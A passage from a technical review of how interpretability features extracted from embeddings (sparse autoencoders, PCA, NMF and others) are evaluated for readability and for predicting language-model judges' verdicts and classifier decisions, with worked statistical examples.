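Even a perfect description cannot reach a correlation of 1 when the replies are only +1, 0 or −1 and the activations vary continuously. If the activations followed a bell curve around zero and every reply had the right sign, the correlation would be $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80. Movva and colleagues' average of 0.33 for their SAEs is therefore less poor than it looks against a maximum of 1. Unreadable features also lower the average, even though an auditor could ignore them. For an auditor, a count with a stricter threshold, say the number of features above 0.6, would be more useful than either summary.

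Choosing the best of five descriptions also raises scores. If the same 300 pairs are used both to choose a description and to test it, its score will tend to be too high, because it was chosen partly because it got lucky on those pairs. This shouldn't produce many false passes. Even with five useless descriptions for each of 32 features, the expected number of features that pass by luck is well below one. But a study that tries only one description per feature will report lower fidelity than one that picks the best of five, even for identical features.

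Neither summary penalises repetition, so a method that returned 32 versions of the refusal feature could get a perfect count. Movva and colleagues therefore also report how many of the passing features have descriptions that differ in meaning.

### Which inputs the test uses

Wedgwood and colleagues check descriptions on pairs with large activations, while Movva and colleagues check them on random pairs with nonzero activations. The difference matters because a feature can have a clear meaning when its activation is large and an unclear one when its activation is smaller.

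Suppose a feature has activations of ±3 on a tenth of its active pairs, nearly all of which involve a refusal, and ±1 on the rest, which mostly differ in curtness. Given the description "refuses the request", the second model is right on 95% of the strong pairs but only 55% of the weak ones. On strong pairs alone the correlation is 0.9. On random active pairs it is

$$\frac{0.1\times 3\times 0.9 + 0.9\times 1\times 0.1}{\sqrt{0.1\times 9+0.9\times 1}} \approx 0.27 .$$

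The description would pass either study's test, but it looks excellent by the first result and poor by the second. Both results are correct for the pairs they cover. However, a classifier that predicts the verdicts uses the activations on every pair, and most activations in this example are weak. Testing a description only on the strongest activations doesn't show that it fits the values that much of the prediction depends on.

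Testing on random active pairs favors sparser methods. In an SAE with 32 features and about four active per pair, each feature is active on an eighth of the pairs on average, and these tend to be the pairs where its property is most marked. A PCA component is active on practically every pair, including many where its activation is close to zero. PCA therefore faces a harder test, which may account for part of the advantage in fidelity that Movva and colleagues find for SAEs. Wedgwood and colleagues use the most strongly activating pairs for every method, which is fairer in this respect.

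Neither test includes pairs on which the feature is inactive, so neither would detect a description that also applies to many of those pairs. Tests on internal representations usually include inactive texts. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes the version in SAEBench, a benchmark for sparse autoencoders. A language model writes the description from 15 short stretches of text that activate the feature, ten where activation is highest and five sampled in proportion to activation. It then gets 14 new stretches in random order: two where activation is highest, two sampled in proportion to activation and ten chosen at random.

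How well such a test penalises vague descriptions depends on which inactive texts it uses. Suppose a feature is active on refusals, and 90% of refusals are brief but only 15% of random texts are. The description "is brief" would be right on 90% of the active texts and 85% of randomly chosen inactive ones, which is close to what "refuses the request" might score. If the inactive texts were all short, helpful answers, "is brief" would be wrong on all of them. Feldhus and Kopf mention tests that use such near misses, which they call distractors. Even without distractors, paired answers give some protection, since a description that applies equally to A and B doesn't help the model choose, but they don't protect against a broad property that often accompanies the real one, as brevity does refusal.

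### Whether automated scores agree with people

Studies that compare the language model's readings with people's have found fair agreement. In *C²R* (2026), which proposes a new way of training SAEs, GPT-5-mini predicted whether features would be active on unseen texts. It matched human annotators in 97.3% of cases, with a correlation of 0.74. The 97.3% probably overstates the agreement. If both figures come from the same yes/no answers, and the model and the people said yes about equally often, then only about one answer in 18 was yes, and always answering no would match the people in over 94% of cases. The correlation is the better guide, and 0.74 is good but not close to perfect. Replacing GPT-5-mini with the larger GPT-5 gave similar scores, with correlations between 0.81 and 0.94 depending on the SAE training method.

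Another check is to score descriptions known to be right. Meissen and colleagues trained linear classifiers to detect labeled attributes of the computer-generated faces and treated each classifier's direction as a feature. The true labels scored 88.2% as descriptions, and descriptions that a language model wrote without seeing the labels scored 85.2%. The true labels scored below 100% because the features detect the attributes imperfectly.

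A score can also be high for reasons unrelated to the description. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) looked for simple rules that pass the usual tests without using the description. One test used fuzzing data from Neuronpedia, a website that stores descriptions and scores for SAE features. The active examples in this data are 17 tokens long and cut so that the feature nearly always peaks at the middle token. The rule "say yes if the middle token is marked" had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on active and inactive examples) of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for language models that had read the descriptions. Neuronpedia does not keep the marks, so Chen reconstructed them. Under a different assumption about where the marks on the inactive examples fell, the rule scored 0.880, and its lead over the language models was no longer statistically significant.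 A rule that used only the number of marks, which does not depend on that assumption, scored 0.969.

OpenAI's original simulation data have a similar flaw. Each file lists the texts that activate a neuron most first. A rule that predicts activity on the first five texts and none on the rest reaches a correlation of 0.227, higher than the 0.160 GPT-4 reached when it simulated activity from the descriptions.

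The language models may not have used these shortcuts. They rarely followed the middle-token rule in the few Neuronpedia examples where it gives the wrong answer (16 per model). Chen also found no evidence that the flaw changes which features rank highest. On texts cut at random, which removes the position shortcut, a commercial model called Jev reached a correlation of 0.331 with the real descriptions and 0.013 after Chen shuffled the descriptions among the features. So the descriptions contain real information, but the size of a score means little unless we know what the best rule without a description would score on the same examples.

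The cropping problem does not arise when the second model reads whole answers in random order, as in the studies of judges. Shuffled descriptions would still be a useful control, because they would expose a model that tends to credit the longer answer with whatever property the prompt names. Such a model could produce a correlation for any feature that tracks length.

Chen also cites a 2026 study by van der Ben and colleagues, which found that the choice of text collection and examples affected scores more than the type of SAE did. Features from randomly initialised networks can also score well, so a good score does not show that the network learned anything.

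### Ratings, intruders and similarity

The most direct alternative is to ask people. Movva and colleagues had three outside machine-learning researchers rate 47 features that predicted people's choices. The raters called all 47 interpretable and 41 of them helpful. But these features had already passed the automated check, and because all of them were rated interpretable, the result can't be used to distinguish a good method from a mediocre one. Mixing in features from PCA without telling the raters which were which would have been more informative. A second, more convincing check used the reasons some annotators had written for preferring an answer. A language model compared 5,000 of these reasons with the features active on the same pair of answers. At least one of the four active features matched the reason in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features drawn at random.

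Feldhus and Kopf observe that researchers who study the inner workings of models use human evaluation less than researchers in related fields, partly because it is expensive and partly because raters struggle to say what a feature with several meanings does.

Intruder tests, which topic-model researchers introduced in 2009, don't require a description of the feature. A person or a language model sees, for example, four texts on which the feature is active and one on which it is not, in random order, and tries to pick out the odd one. For the refusal feature, the four might be refusals to help with a lock, a medical dose, a tax return and a poem, and the fifth might be a helpful answer. Over 20 rounds, random guessing gets four right on average, and eight or more about 3% of the time.

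An intruder test measures whether the active texts share something a reader can notice. It avoids penalising a feature for a clumsy description, but it doesn't reveal what the texts share. If all four active texts happened to be about locks, a reader would find the intruder by its topic and never notice the refusals. For features of answer pairs, the tester has to order each pair so that the activation is positive, or the set would mix opposite cases.

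Computing how similar the active inputs are to one another takes even less work, because it needs no reader. The monosemanticity score, which researchers use for SAEs on images, averages the similarity between images that strongly activate a feature, giving more weight to stronger activations. The score is hard to trust because the similarity usually comes from comparing embeddings. Features are also extracted from embeddings, so images that strongly activate the same feature will often have similar embeddings whether or not a person can see what they share.

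Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, compared the monosemanticity score with several others. They adapted the simulation test to images by cutting each image into patches and having a model caption every patch. A language model wrote a description from the captions and activations of five strongly activating images. A simulator then used the description to predict the activations on the patches of five other strongly activating images and five random ones. The researchers checked this test against people's judgements in a user study. Neither the monosemanticity score nor the usual technical measures, such as reconstruction error and sparsity, correlated with the simulation test, and they did not correlate with one another either. An SAE that rebuilds embeddings accurately with few active features is therefore not necessarily more readable,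 and a ranking of methods by one of these measures may not hold under another. The simulation test can't fairly score a feature for something that captions leave out, because the simulator reads only captions.

### Matching features to annotated concepts

If people have already annotated the concepts in each input, researchers can compare the features with those annotations. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) does this with bird photographs annotated for 312 attributes, such as bill shape or breast pattern, and with COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes labeled for 80 kinds of object.

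They treat each feature as on or off for each image and find the feature that best fits each attribute, as measured by F1. Using one feature per attribute gives low scores when an attribute is split across several features, which is called feature splitting. Suppose four images show a striped belly, and one feature is on for only the first two and another for only the last two. Each feature alone has perfect precision but a recall of one half, so its F1 is 0.67. Counting the attribute as present when either feature is on raises the F1 to 1.

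Klotz and colleagues therefore build small groups of features step by step:

1. They choose the feature that best fits the attribute, by a version of F1 that values precision more than recall. Later features can add images that the first one missed, but they cannot take back its false alarms.
2. They set aside the images that this feature already covers and choose the next feature to fit the rest.
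3. They stop after three features, or earlier if a new one does not improve the group's F1.

The matching score is the average F1 over all attributes. A larger SAE scores higher even with random weights, because more features produce more chance matches. The researchers therefore subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. Groups of features consistently matched the attributes better than single features did. All the SAEs scored well below linear classifiers trained on the embeddings for each attribute, so the embeddings contain much information that the features do not isolate.

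A good match may still be a coincidence of the data. The feature that best matched "sports ball" in one SAE was most active on four tennis scenes, one of which had no visible ball. To identify such coincidences, Klotz and colleagues made pairs of images that differ in one attribute. For example, an image-editing model changed a bird's breast from solid to spotted while keeping the rest of the bird, its pose and the background. In everyday scenes, the model removed one kind of object. After a classifier and human reviewers filtered the results, 2,933 pairs of birds and 2,534 pairs of scenes remained. The researchers estimate that about a tenth of the bird pairs that passed the classifier still contain errors.

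When the breast changes from solid to spotted, the features matched to "spotted" should switch on and those matched to "solid" should switch off. The perturbation score is the average change in the first group minus the average change in the second, so perfect features would score 2. When an object is removed, only the second part applies, so the maximum is 1. The score fell to nearly zero for untrained SAEs and for random activations, but the monosemanticity score was nearly the same for trained and untrained SAEs. Another common measure, which tests how well the features preserve which embeddings are neighbours, was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained one.

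The two scores can diverge as SAEs grow. Klotz and colleagues trained four kinds of SAE with 128 to 4,096 features. On bird embeddings from CLIP, an image encoder trained with captions, TopK SAEs matched the annotations better as they grew to 2,048 features, but their perturbation score peaked early and then dropped sharply. For BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, the two scores moved together and were best at moderate sizes. On the everyday scenes, matching improved up to roughly 1,000 features and then levelled off, while the perturbation score eventually fell for every kind except Matryoshka.

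One possible reason is that bird attributes correlate with species. A feature for a single striped species can match "striped breast" quite well across photographs but stay active when an edit removes the stripes, and a larger SAE has room for more such features. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes, but their results with a second encoder, DINOv2, support this less clearly. The decline was milder, and Matryoshka SAEs on the bird images had their best perturbation scores at the largest sizes.

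Annotations are a firmer standard than a language model's opinion, but they contain errors. A feature for striped breasts scored lower because annotators had missed the stripes in some of the images that activated it. A larger limitation is that a feature gets credit only for concepts that someone thought to annotate. The method would therefore mark a feature as a failure if it captured a bias nobody suspected, even though an auditor looking for such biases would need that feature.

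## How predictive power is scored

Some scores of predictive power work with any embedding, while others require running the model on representations rebuilt from the features.

### Decisions and correct answers

To explain a judge, researchers have to predict the verdicts it gave, including those that people consider wrong. These verdicts can differ greatly from people's preferences. Wedgwood and colleagues found that judges and human annotators agreed on roughly 70% of their main collection of pairs, but that GPT-5.1 agreed with Reddit users on only about 30% of pairs from forums for academic and legal advice. A perfect predictor of the Reddit users' preferences would therefore be wrong about GPT-5.1's verdicts on about 70% of those pairs, and features chosen to predict the users' votes would describe the judge's preferences almost in reverse.

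Wedgwood and colleagues left out questions with an objectively correct answer. On such questions, the verdict should depend mainly on which answer is correct, which concept features are unlikely to capture. The scores therefore apply to questions of taste and advice, and we can infer little from them about how a judge marks mathematics.

### AUC

The measure of predictive power is the AUC of a logistic regression fitted to the features. Suppose the regression scores six pairs of answers, where a higher score means that the judge is more likely to prefer answer A. The pairs where the judge chose A score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and those where it chose B score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. Comparing each A score with each B score gives nine comparisons. The AUC is the share of these in which the A score is higher, with a tie counting as half. The score of 0.9 is above all three B scores, while 0.6 and 0.4 are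 each above only 0.3 and 0.2, so the AUC is 7/9, or about 0.78.

AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Squaring them all would leave it unchanged, so a high AUC doesn't show that a predicted probability of 90% is right 90% of the time. AUC doesn't require a cut-off, but accuracy does, and the choice affects the result. The regression gets four of the six cases right with a cut-off of 0.5 and five with 0.35. Accuracy can also be high simply because one verdict is common. If a judge approves 90% of answers, always predicting approval is 90% accurate, but its AUC is 0.5 because every case has the same score.

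An AUC can be higher than the share of verdicts a method predicts correctly. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, and the judge chooses A half the time, an AUC of 0.61 corresponds to predicting about 58% of verdicts correctly, and 0.81 to about 73%.

The test cases must be new to the extraction method as well as to the classifier. This is easy to overlook when the extraction uses the verdicts, as the lasso and supervised methods do. Suppose a researcher generates 128 features of random noise, uses the verdicts on every pair to keep the 32 most predictive, and then sets some pairs aside for testing. The AUC on those pairs will tend to exceed 0.5, because the selection favored features that happened to fit them.

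### Chance and the ceiling

Wedgwood and colleagues report that their supervised methods improved predictiveness for GPT-5.1 by 138% over the best unsupervised ones. The AUCs were 0.81 and 0.63, and the 138% comes from dividing their gains over chance (0.31/0.13 ≈ 2.38). Dividing the AUCs themselves would give an improvement of 29%. Subtracting chance is reasonable because guessing already gives 0.5, but it makes the result more sensitive to rounding. With AUCs that round to 0.81 and 0.63, the improvement could be anywhere from 126% to 152%.

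Chance gives the bottom of the scale. The top depends on how predictable the verdicts are at all, which researchers can estimate with a ceiling model, an unrestricted predictor trained on the same decisions. The share of the above-chance gain that the features achieve is then

$$\frac{\text{AUC}-0.5}{\text{ceiling}-0.5}.$$

Without a ceiling, an AUC of 0.61 is hard to interpret. If the ceiling is 0.65, the features achieve 0.11/0.15, or 73%, of the possible gain over chance (0.5), and a better extraction method could add little. If the ceiling is 0.94, they achieve only 25%, and most of what predicts the verdicts is missing from the features.

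The highest achievable AUC is below 1 if the judge is inconsistent. If a judge reverses its usual verdict at random on 10% of pairs and otherwise chooses A and B equally often, even a predictor that knew the usual verdict on every pair would reach an AUC of only 0.90. Researchers have measured such ceilings for human preferences, but a judge's verdicts may be easier or harder to predict than people's.

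The choice of ceiling model also affects the share. If the ceiling is a linear classifier fitted to the whole embedding, the share shows how much the extraction method lost. A language model trained on the texts would probably set a higher ceiling, and the share would then also reflect what the encoder left out. Either ceiling is only the best prediction anyone has achieved so far, so the share is too high if a better predictor exists.

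Wedgwood and colleagues express their gains relative to chance, but their supervised network provides a rough ceiling. As long as its AUC of 0.81 comes from pairs it did not train on, the ceiling for GPT-5.1 is at least 0.81. The SAE trained on differences between answers reached 0.61, so its 32 features achieve at most 0.11/0.31, or 35%, of the possible gain. (Even a share of 100% would not show that the features caused the verdicts.)

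### Recovery accuracy, output fidelity and completeness

For internal representations, the model itself can replace the fitted classifier. As before, let $z$ be the original representation, $a = E(z)$ its activations, $\hat z = D(a)$ the rebuilt representation and $g$ the rest of the model. Recovery accuracy is the share of inputs on which $g(\hat z)$ gives the same decision as $g(z)$.

Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, measured the share of model decisions that five extraction methods recovered on seven language models adapted to classify texts. With 20 features per method, the averages over four datasets all fell between 88.9% and 99.8%. These scores should be compared with a baseline as well as with the maximum. If a model labels 70% of texts "not offensive", an extraction method that returned the average representation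 for every text could still recover 70% of the decisions.

Recovery accuracy also ignores how far the output moved. Suppose a model approves an answer when its output is above zero. If rebuilding the representation moves the output from 2.0 to 0.3, the decision stays the same and the case counts as a success. If it moves the output from 0.1 to −0.1, the case counts as a failure, though the change is much smaller. Output fidelity measures the size of these changes. Kůr and colleagues use the root mean square, which for these two cases gives a fidelity error of $\sqrt{(1.7^2+0.2^2)/2}\approx 1.21$.

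Both scores depend on the decoder. If the activations contain everything the model needs but the decoder rebuilds the representation badly, the features will look worse than they are. Completeness removes this dependence by measuring how much of the output the best available predictor could recover from the features. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2020) introduced the idea in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*. They kept the last part of the model, searched for the best way to turn the features back into a representation, and measured how often the model then gave the correct label. They rescaled the result so that chance accuracy scores 0 and the original model's accuracy scores 1, much like the share of the above-chance gain.

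Because this version uses correct labels, it can give a perfect score to features that don't reproduce the model's decisions. Suppose the model and the predictor based on the features are each right on 80% of inputs, but never make mistakes on the same input. Completeness is then 1, although the two disagree on 40% of inputs.

*An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) works out completeness against the model's own decisions for the simplest case, a single feature that is on or off and a decision coded as +1 or −1. The score is

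$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\left(|m_{\text{on}}|\,p_{\text{on}}+|m_{\text{off}}|\,p_{\text{off}}\right),$$

where $p_{\text{on}}$ is the share of inputs on which the feature is on and $m_{\text{on}}$ is the average decision on those inputs, and likewise for off. This is the accuracy of always guessing the more common decision in each group. Suppose a refusal feature is on for 20% of answers, the judge rejects 90% of those, and it splits evenly on the rest. Then $m_{\text{on}}=-0.8$ and $m_{\text{off}}=0$, and the score is $0.5+0.5\times0.8\times0.2=0.58$. The feature is a strong guide where it applies, but it rarely applies.

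Kůr and colleagues also use the model's own outputs and allow any function from the features to the output. The completeness error is the smallest root-mean-square error that any such function achieves. Because any function is allowed, even the raw coordinates of the representation have a completeness error of zero, so completeness doesn't measure readability.

### What reconstruction error guarantees

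Nobody can try every function, so researchers can't compute the completeness error directly. They can, however, bound it with quantities that are easy to measure. Writing $\eta$ for a function from activations to outputs, the three errors are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{reconstruction error} &= \sqrt{\operatorname{mean}\lVert z-\hat z\rVert^2},\\
\text{fidelity error} &= \sqrt{\operatorname{mean}\lVert g(z)-g(\hat z)\rVert^2},\\
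\text{completeness error} &= \inf_{\eta}\sqrt{\operatorname{mean}\lVert g(z)-\eta(a)\rVert^2}.
\end{aligned}$$

Kůr and colleagues prove that

$$\text{completeness error}\;\le\;\text{fidelity error}\;\le\;L\times\text{reconstruction error}.$$

The proof takes two steps:

1. Decoding the activations and running the rest of the model is itself a function from activations to outputs, namely $\eta(a)=g(D(a))$. Its error is the fidelity error. The best function can't do worse than this one, so the completeness error is at most the fidelity error.
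2. Let $L$ be a number such that changing the representation by some distance never changes the output by more than $L$ times that distance. Then $\lVert g(z)-g(\hat z)\rVert\le L\lVert z-\hat z\rVert$ on every input. Squaring both sides, averaging over the inputs and taking the square root gives the remaining inequality.

If $L$ isn't large, a low reconstruction error thus guarantees that the features are nearly complete. The features can also be complete when the error is high, because the output may not depend on what the reconstruction gets wrong. Suppose the representation has two coordinates and the output is three times the first, so that $L=3$. If the decoder turns $(1,1)$ into $(1,0)$, the representation is off by 1 but the output doesn't change. If it turns $(1,1)$ into $(0,1)$, the representation is again off by 1, but the output changes by 3. The bound on the output change is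 3 in both cases, because it depends only on $L$ and the size of the reconstruction error.

Kůr and colleagues tested how far the fidelity error falls below the bound in practice, using ResNet-50, an image classifier. For each of three random seeds, they used 25,000 images, fitted the extraction methods to half of them and measured the errors on the rest. The methods were PCA, NMF, k-means, an SAE and an autoencoder with a nonlinear decoder, with 5, 25 or 50 features. The fidelity error was 25% to 27% of the bound just before the final layer, and 9% to 11% after the last residual stage, slightly earlier in the network.

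The factor of about a quarter (0.26) arises because most of the reconstruction error lay in directions to which the final layer is fairly insensitive. After the last residual stage, the network averages the separate vectors for 49 locations in the image. Errors at different locations partly cancel in the average, leaving about 38% of their potential effect. Multiplying the two factors, 0.26 × 0.38, gives about 0.10.

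These ratios hardly varied between methods, so ranking the methods by reconstruction error at these two layers would give nearly the same order as ranking them by fidelity error. This may not hold at earlier layers, because only averaging and a linear layer follow the two layers tested. That simple structure also made it possible to calculate $L$ exactly.

Kůr and colleagues then looked for better predictors than decoding the activations and running the rest of the network. They refitted that combination and, separately, added a small neural network to correct its errors. The better of the two reduced the error by at most about 9%. Neither improved predictions for k-means before the final layer, because its activations nearly always single out one cluster and the decoded model already outputs the average for that cluster, which is the best guess available. Output fidelity therefore seemed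 to be a good stand-in for completeness in this test, though an untried predictor might do better.

### Ablation scores

The scores so far apply to the whole set of features. Researchers measure how much one feature matters by ablating it, which means setting its activation to zero, rebuilding the representation and checking how the output changes. Le Bail and colleagues compare the result with the output from the full set of features, so that errors in the reconstruction don't count as effects of the feature. They describe three measures: the change in accuracy, the share of decisions that flip, and the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the class probabilities. If ablating a feature changes the probabilities of two classes from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.4 and 0.6, the decision flips and the distance is 0.3.

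These effects can be averaged over all inputs or only over those where the feature is active. Suppose a researcher ablates two features on 1,000 texts:

| Feature | Texts where active | Decisions flipped | Flip rate, all texts | Flip rate, active texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cites a law | 20 | 16 | 1.6% | 80% |
| Formal tone | 1,000 | 50 | 5% | 5% |

Averaging a feature's effect over all texts gives rare features low scores, even if they are decisive when active. Ablating an inactive feature replaces zero with zero and changes nothing, so the average over all inputs equals the average over active inputs multiplied by how often the feature is active. By this measure, formality seems about three times as important as legal citation, although removing the legal citation feature usually reverses the judge's decision on texts that contain a citation.

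Which method scores higher can depend on whether the flip rate is averaged over all texts or only over those where the feature is active. On Llama 3.1 8B, ablating one ICA feature flipped 3.7% of decisions on average, and ICA features are active on every text. ClassifSAE, a supervised SAE from Le Bail and colleagues, had a flip rate of 17.6% on active texts, but its features were active on only about 10% of texts. Multiplying these averages gives a flip rate of roughly 1.8% over all texts, about half that of ICA.

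An auditor who wants to know what drives most decisions should average a feature's effect over all inputs, while someone explaining a single decision needs the effect on inputs where the feature is active. The second measure can rest on very little data. A feature scores 100% if it is active on only two texts and flips the decision on both, so studies that report this measure should also report how often each feature is active.

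Ablating features one at a time also misses duplicates. If two features track refusal and either is enough to make the judge reject an answer, removing only one changes nothing, so both look unimportant. When the decoder and the rest of the model are linear, each feature adds a fixed weight times its activation to the output, so the effects of single ablations add up. Kůr and colleagues found that these effects don't add up when the decoder is nonlinear. With 50 features before ResNet-50's final layer, the summed effects differed from the rebuilt output by about 4.5, while the fidelity errors of the methods with linear decoders were around 6.

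One remedy is to ablate features in groups. Zhu and Luo (2026), in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, did this with features shared by several image networks. For each network they trained a linear classifier on its representations, and for each image they ranked the features by their contribution to the classifier's output for the correct class. They then kept only the top $k$ features, or removed only those. With $\ell$ for the output in each condition, the two scores are averages over images of

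$$\text{sufficiency}=\frac{\ell_{\text{full}}-\ell_{\text{keep}}}{|\ell_{\text{full}}|},\qquad
\text{comprehensiveness}=\frac{\ell_{\text{full}}-\ell_{\text{remove}}}{|\ell_{\text{full}}|}.$$

Comprehensiveness should be high, and sufficiency should be low because the top features should preserve the output by themselves. Both scores can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, so they can't be read as shares of the output. Suppose the full output is 4, made up of +6 from the top features and −2 from the others. Keeping only the top features gives 6, so sufficiency is −0.5. Removing them gives −2, so comprehensiveness is 1.5.

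Agreement between predicted classes is easier to interpret. When Zhu and Luo kept ten shared features per image, the classifier made the same prediction as with all the features on 62% to 88% of images, depending on the network, compared with only 26% to 48% when they removed those ten. The learned features also did better than random perpendicular directions. However, the features are ranked by their support for the correct class, so when the classifier gets an image wrong, the top features support a class it did not choose.

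### Simulatability

None of these scores uses the descriptions. Simulatability tests features and descriptions together, by giving a reader the explanation and asking them to predict the model's decisions. In ConSim, Poché and colleagues use a language model as the reader, in three phases:

1. The reader gets a description of the task and, in most conditions, a list of the features that matter most for each class. Each feature comes with the five words that activate it most strongly or, in other runs, with a label suggested by a language model.
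2. In some conditions, it also sees 20 texts with the classifier's decisions, with or without the features that contributed to each one.
3. It predicts the classifier's decisions on 20 new texts. It gets no explanations for these, because they would give the decisions away.

The score is the share of decisions that the reader predicts correctly. A capable language model could do well just by classifying the texts itself, so the researchers chose 40 texts per experiment, half of which the classifier had misclassified. A reader that always gave the correct label would match the classifier on only half of them. In some runs, the researchers also hid the class names, turning "surgeon" into "Class_0". Explanations clearly helped GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024, when the names were hidden. They made no clear difference when the real names were shown, apparently because the model classified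 the texts itself instead of using the explanations.

The main experiment covered more than 23,000 settings, with classifiers for occupations, film reviews and emotions in tweets. Raw scores aren't comparable across settings, because guessing among ten occupations is harder than guessing whether a review is positive. Poché and colleagues therefore compared the methods two at a time within each setting and ranked them by how many rivals they beat overall:

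| Rank | Explanation based on | Win rate against no explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | NMF | 65% |
| 2 (tie) | SAE | 57% |
| 2 (tie) | ICA | 57% |
| 4 | Raw coordinates | 53% |
| 5 | No explanation | – |
| 6 | PCA | 47% |
| 7 | Singular value decomposition (PCA without centring the data) | 44% |

Explanations based on PCA were thus slightly worse than none. NMF's lead is less secure than it looks in the table. NMF needs non-negative representations, so it could run only on classifiers that the researchers had modified with a ReLU. Where it could be compared with the raw coordinates, it beat them by just one percentage point on average. The ReLU may have made single coordinates more readable than usual, since it acts on each one separately. In a smaller set of experiments where every method could run, NMF came first with GPT-4o-mini and two Gemini 1.5 models as readers, and either SAEs or the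 raw coordinates came second. The SAE was an older design, and Poché and colleagues think its results are probably too low. They did not test human readers, and the ranking might be different with them.

A low simulatability score can come from bad features or bad descriptions, and the score doesn't show which. With the same features, lists of activating words scored higher than labels suggested by a language model, and on half of the datasets those labels did worse than no explanation. Poché and colleagues compared the ranking of methods by simulatability with their ranking by other scores. The strongest correlation, −0.62, was with the share of features active on a typical text, so sparser methods tended to be easier to simulate. Preserving the model's outputs correlated at 0.42 to 0.46, depending on the measure, and completeness at 0.28.

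## Comparisons on text embeddings from a separate encoder

Researchers can compare extraction methods on the verdicts of commercial judges by using embeddings from a separate encoder, because the methods then need only texts and verdicts. Wedgwood and colleagues make the most direct comparison, scoring five methods on both readability and prediction. Movva and colleagues earlier used the same encoder and SAE design to predict people's choices, and their findings help explain the results for judges.

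### Five methods on the same verdicts

Wedgwood and colleagues drew their answer pairs from three collections of human preferences: Community Alignment, LMArena and PRISM. They kept the first exchange of each English conversation and dropped repeated prompts and any questions with an objectively correct answer, which left 27,734 pairs. They randomized the order of the answers in each pair and asked GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash which was better. Each judge agreed with the human choice on 68% to 71% of pairs, and with the other two judges on about 82%.

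All three judges picked the second answer more often than the first, and Claude did so 61% of the time. If Claude always gives the same verdict for the same prompt, it would pick whichever answer came second on at least 22% of pairs. Features of the answers' text can't capture this effect of order, so it lowers the best AUC any of the methods could reach.

Each method produced 32 features. The table shows how many had a description that passed the significance test, and the AUC of a logistic regression on all 32.

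| Method | Readable features | AUC, GPT-5.1 | AUC, Claude | AUC, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differential PCA | 4 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Differential SAE | 18 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Differential SAE with lasso | 7–17 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Supervised PCA | 0–4 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Supervised SAE | 4–6 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

Differential PCA and the differential SAE don't use the verdicts, so they return the same features for every judge. The features from the other three methods depend on the judge, so their counts are given as ranges.

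The differential SAE gave more than four times as many readable features as PCA, and its AUC was only 0.01 to 0.02 lower. Its gain over chance was 85% of PCA's for GPT-5.1 and 94% for the other two judges. Adding the lasso made up the difference in AUC but reduced the number of readable features, leaving only seven for one of the judges. Wedgwood and colleagues give no margins of error, so AUC differences this small shouldn't count for much. The supervised methods' lead of 0.16 or more matters more, but they never produced more than six readable features.

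The two scores in each row cover different sets of features. The regression uses all 32, including those without a valid description. PCA's AUC of 0.63 comes from a regression that includes 28 such features, and the SAE's 0.61 from one that includes 14. For at least one judge, supervised PCA reached an AUC above 0.8 with no readable features. An auditor would want to know how well the readable features predict by themselves, but Wedgwood and colleagues don't report a regression refitted on only those. PCA would probably lose its small lead, since it would have four features left and the SAE would have 18.

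### Where the supervised methods' lead comes from

The advertised gain of "up to" 138% is for GPT-5.1 (0.31/0.13 − 1). The gain is a little over 110% for Claude (0.34/0.16 − 1) and 100% for Gemini (0.34/0.17 − 1). Wedgwood and colleagues conclude from the gain that verdicts depend on the embeddings in a strongly nonlinear way. That may be true, but their supervised network also differs from differential PCA in that it uses the verdicts to decide what to keep from the embeddings and receives the prompt.

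The prompt matters even without hidden layers. Write $p$ for the prompt's embedding, $r_0$ and $r_1$ for the two answers' embeddings, and $\odot$ for multiplication coordinate by coordinate. The network's input for each answer is $p$, $r$, $p\odot r$ and $|p-r|$. Suppose we replace the network with a plain weighted sum of these numbers. The difference between the two answers' scores is then

$$s_1-s_0 = w_1\cdot(r_1-r_0)+w_2\cdot\big(p\odot(r_1-r_0)\big)+w_3\cdot\big(|p-r_1|-|p-r_0|\big).$$

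The prompt's term cancels because it is the same for both answers. The second term remains and lets the weight on each coordinate of the answers' difference change with the prompt, so a linear model with these inputs could learn to some extent that refusing is good for one type of request and bad for another. Differential PCA and the differential SAE can't learn this because they only receive $r_1-r_0$.

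A logistic regression on the network's inputs would have separated the effect of the inputs from that of the hidden layers. Wedgwood and colleagues announce this baseline in their appendix but don't report its result. They also don't report a logistic regression on all 1,536 coordinates of the difference between the answers' embeddings, which would have shown how much PCA and the SAE lost by keeping only 32 features.

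Movva and colleagues ran close equivalents of both tests on people's choices. Using the whole embedding difference instead of 32 SAE features raised the average AUC from 0.672 to 0.703. In a separate test, whose average appears to cover a different set of data, adding terms that combine the prompt with the answers raised it from 0.717 to 0.726. Together these gains come to about 0.04, whereas the supervised methods beat the best unsupervised ones by 0.16 to 0.18. If judges resemble people in this respect, most of that lead must come from something else, and the hidden layers are the obvious candidate. But judges may differ from people. For instance, a judge's view of refusals may depend much more on what the user asked.

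Data leakage may also have raised the AUC. Wedgwood and colleagues train the network on 80% of the pairs and fit the final logistic regression on 80%, but they don't say whether they test the regression on the same 20% they held out from the network. If they drew the two splits independently, the network would have trained on about four fifths of the regression's test pairs, and the AUC would partly reflect memorised verdicts. Even with a single split, the held-out pairs determined when training stopped, which gives the network a slight advantage on them. The same problem could affect the lasso, although choosing 32 of the 128 features leaves much less room for memorising.

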